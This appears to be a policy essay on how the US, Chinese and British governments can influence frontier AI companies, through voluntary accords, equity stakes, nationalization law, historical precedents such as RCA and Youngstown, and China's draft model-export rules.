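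On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing a broader safety accord. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). However, the White House was considering turning it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

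A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can create such a body by himself but needs Congress to give it new powers over companies. Clayton's group would have to rely on persuasion or on the existing powers of the agencies that work with it.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 to set dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put controls in place, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet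 by then to review compliance.

The wording gives the companies a lot of discretion. Each company hires its own auditor, and a company whose committee meets in March could say that it had aimed for January. The published commitments concern how companies monitor their models, and do not require them to train a safer kind of model, stop at some level of capability or give the government a share of their computing power.

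### Whether companies could really refuse

Officials can make a voluntary request hard to refuse if they have other ways to hurt the company. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Commerce Department issued an export directive against Anthropic. The government had by then acted against Anthropic twice in four months, which gave OpenAI's executives good reason to agree, whatever they thought of the request.

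American law has occasionally recognized that an informal request can work like an order. During the Vietnam War, officials often asked aircraft manufacturers to put military work first without issuing formal priority orders. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Defense Production Act could protect the manufacturer from liability even though the requests were informal, since the government could have made them compulsory.

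Voluntary promises can gain legal force later. WilmerHale expects that parts of the June order may appear in procurement standards and contracts. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a claim that it deceived its customers. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it misled them about its compliance.

The opposite argument is that the government asks companies to cooperate because it can't easily force them to. The companies have the models, the people who understand them and most of the computing power needed to test them. In the spring of 2026 the White House needed Anthropic's help with Mythos and kept talking to the company, even while the Pentagon was calling it an unacceptable risk. The June order also lets the developer decide when to release a model, the decision a government would most want to control if it feared the model was dangerous.

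Each side is right about some decisions. Officials can do serious harm to a company that releases a model over their objections, so companies take requests to delay a release seriously. Officials have much less leverage when they want a company to train something new, because it can agree and then do the work slowly or badly. Pressure also works better on one company at a time. If all the leading developers refused a request together, the government could punish them only by giving up most of the American lead, at least for a while.

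### What Buchanan and Collins would trade

In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The AI Grand Bargain", Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, propose a trade between the government and AI companies. The government would help companies get electricity for data centers, recruit talented people from abroad, and protect their research from foreign spies. In return, the companies would help bring AI into defense and intelligence work and cooperate with the government in managing AI's dangers, including those to democratic institutions.

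These give the government more leverage than a $200 million contract does. A developer can find other customers, but it can't issue its own visas or gather foreign intelligence about who is trying to steal its weights. A company that depended on the government for power and security would also have a lasting reason to cooperate, whereas one that gives in to a threat may look for a way out as soon as the threat recedes.

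The trade works only if the government can withhold what it offers. Trump has said that he already gave AI companies the right to build their own power plants, so he can't offer that permission in return for new promises. Security help is hard to withhold because the country would also lose if China stole an uncooperative company's weights. If visas came through a general change in immigration law, every developer would benefit, including one that had promised nothing. Officials would do better to offer benefits they can grant to one company at a time, such as federal land for a data center, and to ask for promises they can check, such as access for government testers.

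A bargain would also have to last longer than an administration. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order within hours of taking office, and a company planning fifteen years ahead for a data center would be unwise to rely on an informal promise from any president. Congress could write the terms into law, which would give companies more reason to trust the government's commitments but would mean their own were no longer voluntary.

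### What Washington could promise about its companies

Together, these means give the government considerable influence over how companies release their models and which safeguards they add. The new classifier that Anthropic trained in June to get Fable 5 back on sale is probably the clearest case of official pressure changing something a developer built. The government also has a good chance of finding at least one supplier for any lawful military use. It has shown much less ability to decide what the next generation of models will be.

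Suppose Washington promised Beijing that no American company would train a model above a certain size for a year. A priority order would not help, because it requires a company to do work rather than stop it. The president might try to allocate chips to other purposes by arguing that they are scarce and essential to defense, but he would be using a wartime supply law to stop production, and the companies would sue. The accord's published terms would not help him either. He would need a new law or the consent of every company able to train such a model.

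A promise that American companies will have outside auditors would be much easier to keep, because the companies have already agreed to hire them. If a company misses the December 31 deadline, foreign governments will be able to see how Washington responds.

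## Equity stakes, mergers and nationalization

A government that owned the leading AI companies outright could order them to stop training larger models. Owning part of a company might not give it that power, because some shares carry no votes. The US government has bought stakes in several companies since 2025, on very different terms.

### What each stake lets the government decide

In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). The money came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Under the terms Intel announced, it must vote with the board on most questions, so its shares strengthen the existing management.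 It can buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which makes selling the factories less attractive. Otherwise the government gains only if the share price rises.

The government has much more control over U.S. Steel but gets no income from it. In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in return for a "golden share", a single share that carries vetoes over certain decisions, such as closing plants. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration has used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

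The proposal for AI companies that has got furthest with the administration came from OpenAI. Its executives suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a public fund, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The model for the fund was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. The talks were "conceptual", and a deal might need an act of Congress. At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion.

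The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) notes that nobody has said whether the shares would carry votes. Votes would hardly matter, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes everyone else's on general matters, and a 5% stake would have less than 4% of the votes. Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to a Reuters source cited by CoinGape. When TIME later asked Trump whether he would take stakes in the two companies, he said, "I might".

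A small stake can still be very profitable. Abu Dhabi's technology fund, MGX, has shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its gain on Anthropic alone was about $20 billion after the company's first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to hold a large enough stake in the largest AI companies to control them. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares. The Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that he expects the tax to create a fund of nearly $7 trillion, enough to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The president would nominate seven commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, who would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Shortly before he introduced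 the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each board. Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*.

| Stake | Income | Votes | What the government could decide |
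|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% (2025) | Yes, if the shares rise | Must usually side with the board | Almost nothing |
| U.S. Steel, golden share (2025) | None | Vetoes over listed decisions | Can stop a plant from closing |
| OpenAI and others, 5% each (discussed) | Yes | Not settled | Very little, even with votes |
| Largest AI companies, 50% each (Sanders's bill) | Yes | Yes, with half the board seats | Could block decisions but not impose them |

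With half the seats on a company's board, the commissioners could block a training run but could not make the company train a model for the navy, because the other directors could vote against it. The commissioners would also be independent of the White House, so a president who had promised Beijing a one-year pause would still have to persuade them to vote for it.

The bill might also weaken Google, one of the leading developers. It would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*. This would cut Gemini off from Google's advertising profits, which help pay for it.

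A golden share would suit a government that wanted control rather than money. It could give officials a veto over publishing model weights, moving them abroad or starting a training run above a certain size. The veto over training runs would let Washington promise a pause without passing a new law each time. But Trump got the U.S. Steel share because he could have blocked the Nippon takeover, and he would need comparable leverage over OpenAI to get one there.

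Some people who favor public stakes think the stakes should give the government no control over the companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries that a government with a financial interest in a company will be slower to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. He would put any shares in a separate public fund, cap or suspend their voting rights, and give the government no say over what models may answer. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but leave the companies in control of the AI lead.

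### Control without ownership

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, used the term "soft nationalization" for a state increasing its control over companies through many partial measures, without taking full ownership. It described thirteen groups of measures, ranging from reporting rules and security clearances to board seats and majority shareholdings. The group expected the US government to combine them as its security worries grew and to take companies over completely only as a last resort. It thought a full takeover would cost too much and damage the competition that had helped put American companies ahead.

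In 2025 the government mostly moved the other way. It dropped Biden's reporting order and announced the end of his export rule on model weights. The prediction fits 2026 much better. The 2024 list included a government whitelist of customers, and in June Commerce Secretary Lutnick approved one for Claude Mythos 5. Officials also arranged early access to new models, barred Claude from Pentagon systems and got six companies to promise outside audits.

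But the government's control has not grown steadily. Lutnick withdrew his order after eighteen days, and the audits are voluntary. By late November it had no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, no seat on either board and no veto over what they trained.

The term is also so broad that the prediction is hard to test. Banks and drug companies are licensed and inspected, but few people would say the government has nationalized them. A stricter test is whether officials make decisions an owner would normally make. For a few days in June, officials decided who could buy Mythos 5, but they have not yet decided what Anthropic should build.

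### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

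Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to take property has to come from the Constitution or from Congress, and Truman could point to neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labor disputes and had decided against it. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will.

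A president who seized OpenAI today would have trouble under Jackson's test, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress has said nothing about AI companies, but that would still leave the seizure in Jackson's middle category, where the president's authority is uncertain.

*Youngstown* restrains presidents much more than the government as a whole. Justice Black accepted that Congress could authorize the taking of private property for public use. So if Congress passed a law to take over the frontier developers, the main constitutional question would be how much the government had to pay their owners.

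### What the companies would cost

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This usually means the market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets, so the government couldn't refuse to pay for model weights or training methods on the ground that they are only information.

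OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in its November funding round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Buying both companies at those valuations would cost about $3 trillion, more than half of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year.

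This figure counts shares that Anthropic has promised to its staff. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion and the pair would cost about $2.55 trillion. The government would also take over the companies' bills. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion. Neither total includes Google's Gemini or xAI's models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion, though the government could try to take only its AI business.

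A government could pay much less by copying a company's model weights than by taking over the company. Courts normally base compensation on what the owner has lost, not on what the government has gained. If the Army copied Claude and ran it only on its own networks, Anthropic could keep selling to everyone else, and might be owed little more than the Army would have paid as a customer. The government could owe far more if it also took the power to transfer the model. If it gave the copy to an ally, Anthropic would probably lose its customers in that country too, and giving it to China might destroy a large part of the company's value.

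Under Sanders's bill, the government would take half of each company's stock as a tax, so it would not pay for it. Shareholders would certainly argue that the tax was really a taking. Courts have usually refused to treat taxes as takings, but they have never ruled on a federal tax that companies must pay with half their stock.

### Staff who can resign

If the US government seized an AI company, it would soon need the company's researchers to build a new model, because frontier models go out of date within months. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, so the government could not make them stay.

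Legal control of an AI company does not guarantee that its staff will stay. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but after it did, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. If they had left, the board would have kept the weights of GPT-4 but had almost nobody to train its successor.

Anthropic's employees can afford to leave. HeadTopics, citing CNBC, reports that about 5,300 of them had shares worth around $232 billion at the listing price, or roughly $44 million each on average. A seizure would make leaving easier, because the government would have to buy their shares and they would no longer have a reason to stay until the rest of their stock vested. The government could offer large bonuses to keep them, but these might not persuade the employees who joined because they cared how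 the company used its models.

Suppose that in month 0 the government seizes company X from the earlier example, and most of X's researchers resign. The government now has the best model in the world and can run it as much as it likes. But the foreign rival still matches that model in month 7, and X will probably have nothing new by then. The government has lost the researchers' skills, and the country loses them too if the researchers go abroad instead of to Y.

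### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The US government has twice pressed rival companies to combine their technology without buying the companies. The first case involved airplanes. In early 1917, two competitors, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, owned the two most important groups of American aircraft patents. The Wright brothers had spent years suing Glenn Curtiss over methods of controlling a plane in flight, and Wright-Martin was now demanding royalties from other manufacturers. The Army and Navy were about to need thousands of planes.

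In March 1917 Congress appropriated $1 million to acquire the basic aircraft patents, by compulsory purchase if necessary. The government never had to use that power. By July the manufacturers had formed an association at the urging of the government's aviation advisers. Members could use one another's patents for $200 a plane, and most of these fees went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss until each had received $2 million.

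The pool settled the patent disputes but did not put the United States ahead. American factories built more than 10,000 planes during the war, but most were trainers, and the main combat plane they made for the Army was a British design. Europeans had learned to build better aircraft while fighting, and sharing patents did not give American manufacturers that experience.

Historians also disagree about whether patents caused the delay. In *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* (2015), Ron Katznelson and John Howells argue that patents did not cause it, and that the government threatened compulsory purchase to push royalties down. The association dissolved in 1975, after the Justice Department sued it for reducing competition in research.

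### The Radio Corporation of America

The Navy's intervention in radio did more for the national position. Before the First World War, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company dominated commercial radio in the United States. The Navy took over its stations in 1917 and afterward tried to keep radio under government control, but Congress refused. In the spring of 1919, Navy officers learned that General Electric was about to sell Marconi its best long-distance transmitters, with exclusive rights.

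The officers asked General Electric not to sell. They had no clear legal power to stop the sale, so they appealed to the company's patriotism and encouraged it to form an American radio company instead. General Electric had just given up its biggest potential customer and needed another. It bought Marconi's American subsidiary and in October 1919 turned it into the Radio Corporation of America, or RCA. The new company limited foreign ownership to 20%, required its directors to be American citizens and let a government representative attend board meetings. By 1921 it could use about 2,000 patents through agreements with AT&T, Westinghouse and others.

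In under a year, and without spending public money on shares, the government helped move control of the American end of transatlantic radio from a British company to an American one, RCA. But RCA decided for itself how to deal with foreign companies. It soon agreed with British Marconi to share patents and divide territories, and later joined British, French and German companies in a consortium for South America. In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse for restricting competition, and General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA.

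RCA is the better precedent for what a government might do with AI companies, because the Navy wanted to keep a working technology out of foreign control. But AI companies would be harder to combine than the radio companies, which could pool their patents. A patent has to describe the invention, so a competitor needs only permission to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best training methods secret, so to pool them they would have to teach them to each other.

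### Would one project have a longer lead?

People who want to merge the frontier developers into one project hope it would get further ahead than any of them could alone. Three companies with equal numbers of chips could together do a training run three times as large as any one of them could. They would also stop repeating one another's experiments. With no domestic competitor a few weeks behind, the project could use more of its lead for safety testing.

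Whether a merger would increase the lead depends on where progress comes from. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of finding an important improvement within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, and a merged project would have to beat that to be worthwhile. It might do so if the improvement needed more chips than any one company has, but probably not if it came from an idea that most researchers thought was bad, because a single management would be less likely to fund it.

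The R Street Institute makes a similar argument against every form of nationalization. It says competition reveals which ideas work, and that officials who own part of an industry will end up choosing which companies succeed. It points out that a few years ago the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI companies.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in November 2026 its model led Epoch AI's index. If the government had merged American AI research into one project in 2020, Anthropic's founders would have had nowhere else in the country to do that research.

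The institute is less convincing when it treats a 5% stake and a full takeover as the same danger, because shares without votes don't let officials choose a research program. The Illinois steel plant supports its case well, though, since politicians used a stake there to overrule a business decision. An administration with that kind of veto over an AI company could press the company to change its models' responses about politics.

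### Security, and who would control the project

Supporters of a single project also say it would be easier to guard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, on which only the top two levels protect against a determined foreign state. When he wrote, no AI company had reached the third level. He thinks a national project could be the most secure kind because the government could impose its own standards.

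Those standards would shock AI researchers. Belfield mentions windowless rooms, no personal phones, questions about finances and sexual preferences, and official approval for trips to foreign conferences. He expects these rules to badly hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. A project could therefore keep its secrets from China and still lose part of its lead, because it had fewer good researchers working more slowly.

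In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, were unsure whether merging companies' AGI projects would improve security. There would be fewer places to attack, but foreign spies would try harder to get into the merged project, and the government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them. Davidson and Hadshar were also unsure how a merger would affect the race with China. A single project might have a large enough lead to slow down, or it might frighten China into speeding up.

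Their clearest objection was that merging would concentrate power. When companies compete, a customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, and no single group has all the most capable AI. With one project, a few people would control systems that nobody else in the West could match, and they might use them against political opponents. For this reason, they guessed that merging would be harmful overall, but said they were very uncertain. They thought it more useful to make either outcome safer than to push for one project.

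The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with a world much like today's, in which companies develop AI with little regulation. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. They think a national project would reduce misuse by outsiders, such as terrorists, but increase the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. They would rather have governments build the means to halt AI development everywhere.

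### An allied project instead of a national one

Belfield tries to keep the advantages of one project while reducing these dangers. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, modeled partly on the program that developed the F-35 fighter. He rejects nationalization because buying the companies would cost trillions and taking them without payment would face fierce legal and political resistance.

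The partners would begin by jointly buying the next generation of AI chips and training one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for larger ones. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so that the remaining private projects would have to join. This would avoid a seizure, but a company that could no longer buy chips would be unlikely to see joining as voluntary, and without a new law it might well sue.

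Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgments, and he says that experts disagree. He ranks a national project worst for misuse by whoever runs it. Barnett and Scher rate a national project's risk of misuse as low, but they mean misuse by outsiders. A government could hold both views, and might worry less about misusing its own project than its neighbors would.

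The strongest part of his argument is that a project with many partners would give a rival less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the American president would struggle to plan one without an ally or a company finding out. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was due to start and how risky they thought it was. They could show a rival an edited version of this information, whereas the US government couldn't promise to do the same for companies it doesn't control.

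But the rival would then be bargaining with a coalition. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting its partners, who could leave if they disliked those decisions. Some partners would be hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines used to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. If Washington shut its allies out, Belfield thinks they might threaten to start their own project, though he doubts they could do without American military protection.

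## How far China and Britain hold what their AI companies build

American courts and the Constitution limit what the US government can make a company do. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and can pressure companies in many ways. Britain has one of the world's best AI laboratories, in London, but an American company owns it.

### China's developers and the state's ways to reach them

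China's leading developers compete with one another much as American developers do. DeepSeek began as an offshoot of a hedge fund. Moonshot is a startup, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba and Tencent train their own models and have invested in Moonshot and Z.ai, as Google has invested in Anthropic. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a popular chatbot called Doubao.

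Communist Party rules require a party organization in any company with at least three party members. In a private company, this organization gives officials a channel to the managers but usually no formal vote on what the company builds. State funds also buy tiny stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. Officials wanted such stakes mainly to oversee online media, but the board seat gives them more influence than the US government would get from a 5% stake in OpenAI.

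China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work. Officials could cite it to demand a copy of a model's weights, though no such demand is publicly known. Developers must register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public and keep the chatbots' answers within political limits. The American government has no comparable power over what a chatbot may say.

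A Chinese company that resists officials can lose a great deal. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in October 2020, they stopped the company's affiliate Ant Group from listing on the stock market. Another regulator later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies it can already influence in many ways.

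The same essay warns that "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance". The best example is in an August 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. It said officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but DeepSeek could not get its next model to train properly on them and went back to Nvidia's. If the report is right, officials could influence which chips DeepSeek tried but could not make the training work.

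It is unclear how much these companies do for the Chinese military. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the military, but gave no public proof. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies openly use American models.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The best-documented case of China using its power over an AI company involves Manus, a startup whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research. The agent has relied on other companies' models, including Claude, so Manus is not a frontier developer. Manus started in China and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in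 China.

On April 27, 2026, China's top economic planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua carried the official announcement in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The agency gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the decision is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the country's 2021 investment rules.

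By then the deal had closed, and Meta had put Manus's technology into some of its own products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a Financial Times source who saw the order as mostly a warning, because a finished deal is hard to undo. But in August Manus announced it would become independent again, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

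Like company X in the earlier example, Manus had moved to a neutral country, but the Chinese government still had power over it. Accounts differ on how much of the work had moved. Meta said most of the employees were in Singapore, while IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing The New York Times, puts the development teams in Beijing and Wuhan. The Chinese government also had other leverage. It had reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China in March, and Meta had earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly advertisers. But Meta's engineers had worked with the technology for months, and undoing the sale could not erase what they had learned.

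### Reports that officials have not confirmed

Beijing may also control where AI researchers travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Its sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). If the report is accurate, China has some protection against losses such as thirty researchers resigning to join a foreign rival.

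IBTimes UK relays a claim that American investors now need Beijing's approval to invest in Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, another AI developer. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* quotes a spokesman for the planning agency saying it had never required technology companies "not to accept foreign investment". Both claims could be true, because officials can require approval for an investment without telling the company to refuse it.

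### China's draft rules on exporting models

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a license, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover, for example, AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking government systems.

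The license requirement would cover the weights, source code and training methods of large models that meet any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of the operations needed to meet the first test. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have enough parameters to meet the second.

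On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions to the list as a proposal. But since October 16, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes the exact scope of this requirement is unsettled.

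The table shows how the draft would treat a large model that meets one of the tests. It draws on The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
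| Through a website, an app or an API | No license |
| As weights that are already public | No license |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic license after registration |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Could qualify for an automatic license |
| As weights licensed to a foreign company | Ordinary license |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models through hosted access, but the Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access. The Chinese approach makes more sense in one respect, because a developer can switch off hosted access later but can't recall weights once they are released. Yet the draft is stricter about giving weights to one foreign company than about publishing them for everyone. Registration would at least tell officials about a release before it happened. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer,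 had already registered by October 22, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

### Why Beijing let companies publish their weights

Beijing has had the legal means to restrict open-weight models for years. In 2020 it added algorithms to its export control list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets. Beijing did not make a similar effort to restrict the export of model weights, although Chinese developers were giving away some of their best models.

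Officials may simply have liked the results. Free models help the government's drive to bring AI into many industries. They also attract foreign developers, some of whom later become customers of Chinese cloud companies.

The developers also had commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A company short of chips can't serve millions of foreign users, but it can let them run the model on their own computers. ChinaTalk adds that openness won Chinese companies trust and recognition abroad, at the cost of revenue. A company behind the frontier also gives up less by publishing, because customers who want the best model can already rent it from an American company.

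Another explanation is that Beijing has less control than its laws suggest. The Cairo Review points out that a lab under tight control could lose its best researchers. That gives officials a reason to interfere sparingly, but it doesn't show that they lack control. An open release that a company made against official orders would be better evidence, and none is publicly known.

In 2026 security began to conflict with openness, which made the explanations easier to test. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes talks about such limits between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who said China would have to accept that "some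 models will eventually become dangerous".

The companies changed their releases before any final rule required it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that after the October draft, Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of new models. This suggests that officials can influence releases when they want to, and that they had earlier chosen not to.

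The evidence is inconclusive, because Alibaba also has more to gain from charging for Qwen as the model gets closer to the best American ones. The draft even gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, since weights that are already public would stay exempt. Most likely, companies published their weights for commercial reasons and officials approved of the results. Both now seem less sure about publishing the strongest models.

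### Whose models Google DeepMind makes

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops Gemini and has its headquarters in London.

Gemini is partly British by Reich's test, which was where the work is done, because researchers in London and California develop it together. It is American by ownership and control. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, which can't overrule its parent, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes at Alphabet. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence without getting it.

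American analysts usually treat the laboratory as American. Chan includes it among American robotics firms, and the Cairo Review lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in discussing which companies Washington might take over.

Washington could also affect DeepMind's London laboratory without taking anything over. If the Commerce Department sent Google a letter about Gemini like the one it sent Anthropic in June, Google would have to cut off most of DeepMind's British researchers from weights stored in the United States. They helped build the model, but they are foreign persons under American export rules. Britain has no comparable power over Google's staff in California.

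### What Britain could still block

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block or set conditions on a deal that threatens national security. AI is one of 17 sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company. But the Act does not cover deals completed before November 12, 2020, so ministers cannot use it to reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

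Under the National Security and Investment Act, British ministers could intervene if Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind's British company, even to another American buyer. They could approve the sale on condition that the research stayed in London. The Act also covers assets such as software and trade secrets. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They might also stop Google from licensing DeepMind's code or model weights to a foreign buyer, if these had a close enough connection with Britain.

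All of this depends on someone acquiring something. If Google moves a research team from London to California, the researchers take their knowledge with them, and there may be no deal for ministers to review. The Act also doesn't give ministers a copy of Gemini or let them decide what DeepMind trains next.

Parliament could pass a stronger law very quickly. On April 12, 2025, it took one day to pass an act that let ministers direct the British Steel works at Scunthorpe, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces. President Truman tried to keep American steel mills running without such a law and lost in court. The British act could keep the steelworks under ministers' control because a blast furnace can't leave the country. A similar law for DeepMind would give ministers power over its London offices and any weights on British servers, but Google would keep its other copies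 of the weights, most of its computers and its Californian researchers.

Britain therefore gets most of its access by agreement. Its AI Security Institute tests new models with the developers' consent, and in December 2025 DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models.

### How much the political system matters

A government's power to direct AI companies varies most with the political system. Chinese officials can threaten a company with little fear that a court will stop them, whereas in the United States Anthropic won an injunction against Hegseth within weeks. Britain's Parliament has few constitutional limits, but the company it would most want to direct is foreign-owned and does much of its work abroad. In every system, the government depends on researchers who know more about the work than officials do.

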